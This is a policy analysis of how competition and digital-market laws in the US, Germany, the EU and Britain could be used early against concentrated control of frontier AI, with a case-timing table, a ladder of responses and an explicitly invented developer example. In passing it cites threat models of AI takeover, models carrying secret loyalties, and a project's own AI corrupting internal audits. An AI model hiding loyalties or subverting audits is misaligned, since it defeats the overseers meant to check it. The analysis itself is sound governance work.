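Section 7 of the US Clayton Act prohibits mergers that "may" substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court said that Congress wanted to stop trends toward less competition while they were just beginning. The Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and the companies abandoned the deal two months later.

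The incipiency standard covers acquisitions, not a company's own growth. In the United States, a monopoly won through a better product, business skill or luck is lawful. A company breaks the law by attempting to monopolise a market if it acts anticompetitively, specifically intends to gain a monopoly and has a dangerous probability of succeeding. These three conditions are similar to the aim, capacity and imminence that courts weigh when they consider banning a political party.

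Germany has had a rule against market tipping since January 2021. A market tips when so many users join one platform that its rivals can't attract enough of them to compete. The authorities can intervene if a platform with superior market power hinders rivals from building their own networks and seriously threatens competition on the merits, even if it doesn't yet dominate the market. But the rule depends on network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it. These are weak for a chatbot, though they could be stronger for agents that deal with one another.

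The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on gatekeepers, companies that other businesses rely on to reach their customers. A gatekeeper must have an entrenched and durable position, or be likely to have one in the near future. Prighter's *EU Digital Markets Act Recital 21*, a reprint of part of the law, says such a position is likely once a company has served a very large number of users in at least three member states for at least three years, which is a long time to wait in AI.

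The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) treats a company more lightly if its entrenchment is only foreseeable. Under Article 17, the European Commission may then impose only the duties needed to stop the company from entrenching itself by unfair means. This is a useful model for matching a response to the strength of the evidence.

In Britain, the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity. To qualify, the company must have substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. *Part 1 Digital Markets* of the Act requires the CMA to look at least five years ahead, but the official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, say the CMA does not have to show that the power will definitely last that long.

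Strategic market status is the clearest example of a law that acts on capacity alone. Designation does not establish wrongdoing (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). But only corporate groups with at least £25 billion in worldwide turnover or £1 billion in UK turnover can be designated (Clifford Chance, 2024). A developer that kept its best system for its own research might earn too little to qualify.

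### How long the cases have taken

By early December 2026, authorities had used these and related powers on several AI and cloud companies.

| Case | Start | Latest result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Nvidia's purchase of Arm | Deal announced in September 2020 | Abandoned in February 2022 | 17 months |
| Germany: Microsoft's importance across markets | March 2023 | Designated in September 2024 | 18 months |
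| UK: cloud market investigation | 5 October 2023 | Final report on 31 July 2025 | 22 months |
| UK: Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | December 2023 | Outside the merger rules, March 2025 | 15 months |
| EU: Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services | 18 November 2025 | Final decision pending on 30 November 2026 | Over 12 months |
| UK: Microsoft's business software | 14 May 2026 | Designation proposed on 16 October 2026 | 9 months to the final deadline |

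The German case fell under a separate rule for companies of paramount significance across markets, not the tipping rule. The partnership case shows a gap in merger law. The CMA found that Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but did not later gain control of it, so the CMA could not investigate the partnership as a merger.

Britain's cloud inquiry shows how an early warning can lead to a weaker response than the one recommended. The *Cloud services market investigation* by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating Amazon and Microsoft for strategic market status. In March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, the CMA instead accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on cloud services and announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations*,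 the law firm Macfarlanes expected the decision to raise questions about whether the CMA was under-using its new powers.

The commitments have had some effect. The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip* reports that both companies have removed data transfer fees for customers who switch provider and begun connecting their data centres with rivals'. But 38 months after the cloud inquiry began, the CMA had imposed no binding rules on either company's cloud services.

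The software case concerns AI more directly, because the CMA plans to examine whether customers can freely choose AI tools and whether rivals can compete fairly with Microsoft's Copilot. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) explains that the CMA would treat cloud services as an "adjacent activity", so it could act if Microsoft used its strength in software to distort competition there. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision. Microsoft rejects the findings and says its products work alongside competing services.

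The European Commission announced in June 2026 that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should probably count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, although neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). CNA reported on 30 November that a final decision was due within weeks (*Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). The companies would then have six months to comply, according to The Business Times (*Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech rules*). Even a December decision would therefore change little before June 2027, about 19 months after the Commission opened the cases.

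*Clouded Judgment*, from the law and economics research centre ICLE, objects that the Commission is confusing size with gatekeeping. These would be the first designations to rest entirely on qualitative criteria. The objection has some force, because a large cloud company may have customers who can leave. But strict numerical thresholds would miss a supplier whose few customers can't manage without it.

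These laws are written to allow early action, but the cases have mostly taken one to two years, and some ended without binding duties. The laws also all protect competition, and none directly covers a chief executive who removes the last internal veto while the market stays competitive.

### A ladder of responses

The following ladder combines competition remedies with measures that Forethought recommends against coups. The order and triggers are an illustration, not an established standard.

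| Response | Trigger | Main cost | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inquiry | One indicator passes its warning level | Staff time and legal fees | Yes |
| 2. Disclosure | The company can't explain the reading with records | Exposure of trade secrets | The duty can end, but published facts stay public |
| 3. Access for auditors | A second indicator gives a warning, or records conflict | Security risks and engineers' time | Access can end, but auditors keep their knowledge |
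| 4. Several suppliers | An agency could not replace its supplier in time | Duplicate systems, perhaps with a weaker model | Yes, when contracts end |
| 5. Wider sharing of capabilities | The company keeps its best system for itself while its lead grows | Misuse and lost revenue | Yes for monitored access, no for published weights |
| 6. Merger conditions | A deal would strengthen a company already above a warning level | Lost efficiency and years of supervision | Mostly, though a completed merger is hard to undo |
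| 7. Structural separation | Milder measures have failed and the company can outlast them | Long litigation and disrupted research | Rarely |

Some responses shouldn't wait for those above them in the table. A government can buy from a second supplier before any company gives cause for concern, and an authority can set merger conditions only when there is a merger. Nvidia, for instance, has promised to keep Hugging Face open. An authority could make that promise a binding condition, with a penalty for breaking it.

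Forethought wants military systems to come from several providers that rely on different AI projects, because a single project could otherwise subvert all the systems. The tendering process may need to change too. Tech Policy Press reports that smaller British cloud companies see public procurement as a barrier, and that some think contracts were not fairly put out to tender.

Structural separation means splitting a company, for example by separating its cloud business from its model development. This can take years, and a court may refuse to order it. The United States sued AT&T in 1974, and the break-up was completed in 1984. It sued Google over internet search in October 2020, and in September 2025 a judge declined to make Google sell the Chrome browser. Separation would also do little to reduce the compute of a developer that rents its chips. A limit on exclusive leases would address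 that more directly, and an authority could lift the limit later.

### One company over four quarters

Larkfield is an invented frontier developer whose regulator has the powers to take every step on the ladder. The warning level for Larkfield's share of the five leading developers' compute is 30%. The percentages in the table's fifth row are based on the invented error rates from the section on combining indicators.

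| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | 31% | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| Internal inference / external inference | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Lead over nearest rival | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| Fewest people needed for any major act | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that the warning is real | 14% | 23% | 70% | Not calculated |
| New response | Inquiry | Disclosure, second supplier | Auditors, merger conditions | Monitored sharing |

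In the first quarter, Larkfield leases a rival's data centre and passes the warning level. When the regulator asks why, Larkfield says it needs capacity for a product launch. This is plausible, so the regulator keeps the file open but does nothing more.

In the second quarter, Larkfield's ratio of internal to external inference doubles while its rivals' ratios stay flat. The new lease could explain both warnings, so the second adds little evidence and the chance rises only to 23%. The regulator orders a confidential quarterly breakdown of Larkfield's compute. Separately, a benefits office that would need 80 days to recover from losing Larkfield's model starts running a second model as well.

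By the third quarter there has been no launch, and Larkfield's lead has grown to five months. The chief executive has also gained the power to dismiss the head of security and can now, acting alone, use models without safeguards. If this third indicator is as accurate as the others and independent of them, the chance rises to 70%. The regulator sends in auditors, who find no secret loyalty but confirm that large research projects have taken capacity from customers. The regulator also allows Larkfield to buy a cloud company only if that company keeps serving Larkfield's rivals on equal terms.

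Larkfield restores the second approval in the fourth quarter. It also gives customers monitored access to the model it had withheld, and they regain compute. The regulator reduces the audits to one a year but keeps the merger conditions, and the benefits office keeps its second supplier. None of this requires anyone to decide whether the chief executive meant any harm.

If Larkfield had refused the auditors, the regulator should have started preparing a separation case. Such a case could take years, so the regulator would also need a temporary measure, such as a freeze on new exclusive leases. A 70% chance still leaves a 30% chance that the company is harmless, which is a lot of doubt for a remedy as hard to undo as separation.

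The example also assumes that the regulator already has the powers it needs. Britain's CMA took five months just to move from opening the Microsoft software case to proposing a designation. A regulator that first had to ask for new legislation would still be waiting for it when Larkfield's chief executive gained sole control.

### Fewer developers might be safer

The main drawback of dispersing control is that competition may press developers to skimp on safety. 80,000 Hours argues that a sole developer would not face this pressure, which might make a takeover by AI itself less likely. It also argues that if one country held all the power, the risk of war between great powers would disappear. Forethought adds that a centralised project could invest more in safety and protect its models better from theft.

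Forethought replies that a single project would be very hard to check for secret loyalties, because outsiders would lack the expertise and the project's own AI might corrupt an internal audit. The project would have no competitors pushing it to share its best systems, and one hidden flaw could affect every government system at once. 80,000 Hours adds that the struggle to become the sole developer could itself lead companies to take more risks.

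This objection is serious for proposals to break up a careful leader or subsidise many new entrants, but much weaker for inquiries and audits, which can make a small number of developers safer without adding another. If a government does centralise development, Forethought recommends letting several organisations sell access to the resulting systems and having courts and legislators oversee the project.

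### Sharing spreads dangerous abilities

A system that helps a legislature understand a complicated bill might also help someone design a weapon, so the case for sharing depends on the capability. Forethought divides the most relevant ones roughly as follows:

- Military capabilities should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them.
- Cyber capabilities should go first to people who defend critical systems, under close monitoring.
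- Capabilities for AI research should go to employees from several teams and to auditors.
- Strategic advice should usually be public. If that would be dangerous, board members, auditors and representatives of all political parties should still have it.

This reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Each additional user can misuse or leak a system, even if exclusive use by one executive is worse. Monitored access is therefore a better starting point than publishing weights, and a regulator should be able to suspend that access.

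### Intervention can empower someone else

80,000 Hours warns that government oversight might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. The Department of War has dropped one supplier that refused some military uses, and a future government could use a warning about concentrated control as a pretext for dropping another that refused.

Restrictions on a leading company can help its closest rival. Microsoft complains that the EU is ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. The Open Markets Institute, a campaign group that supports designating Amazon and Microsoft, also wants the Commission to investigate Google. An authority should therefore estimate who would gain from each measure and apply basic duties, such as disclosure, to every frontier developer.

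Slowing a developer may help a rival in another country. If Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, a measure that delayed all American developers for a year could give Chinese developers the lead. An audit is unlikely to have that effect, but an order to stop training might. Intervention by a foreign regulator can also provoke the developer's home government. The Business Times reports that the EU's Digital Markets Act has angered President Trump and complicated trade talks.

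Warnings can also backfire by encouraging others to seek control before someone else gets it. 80,000 Hours suggests using less adversarial language and favoring work that is hard to misuse, such as transparency and audits. For example, a regulator could announce what an indicator reading means without accusing anyone of planning a power grab.

### A leader can remove safeguards

A determined chief executive or president might cancel audits and dismiss the people who object. Forethought acknowledges this risk but argues for building safeguards anyway. A government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people may resist losing information or a vote. It is also harder to find a plausible excuse for abolishing safeguards that are efficient. Some leaders might never plan to seize power but would take it if the opportunity arose, so removing easy opportunities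 could prevent many attempts.

Forethought also argues that even powerful people should support safeguards if they don't know who will end up in control. This argument is less convincing once one company is clearly ahead, because its leaders then have a good idea who will win. This is another reason to agree on the rules while the leading developers are still close together.

Safeguards work best when removing one requires the consent of several institutions and triggers a public notice. For example, a contract could require the company to tell the legislature within a week if its leader ended an auditor's access.

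### Watching the watchers

An authority that could inspect every frontier developer and restrict their growth would itself hold a lot of power. It could protect a favoured company, punish a critic or leak secrets to a rival. One safeguard is to have one body measure the indicators, another choose the response, and a court review any response stronger than an inquiry or a request for information. Government departments that buy AI would supply evidence but have no vote.

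Forethought recommends that legislators from all major parties see sensitive information about AI projects. They could also see the regulator's reasons for its decisions, including decisions not to act, since regulators can be too close to the companies they oversee. Some smaller cloud companies in Britain told the CMA that the largest providers have unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants. In ITPro's *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, a technology trade body complains that successive inquiries into software licensing have produced no timeline for action.

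Fixed deadlines would help. For example, a regulator might have to act within 60 days of a warning or explain why it has not, and justify any restriction again every year with fresh evidence. The regulator should also avoid relying on the company's own AI to analyse that evidence.

Authorities in other countries provide a further check, because the developer's home government can't dismiss them. If the American authorities protected a favoured developer, the CMA or the European Commission could still investigate its business in Britain or the EU. But they would find it much harder to inspect an unreleased model that runs only in American data centres.
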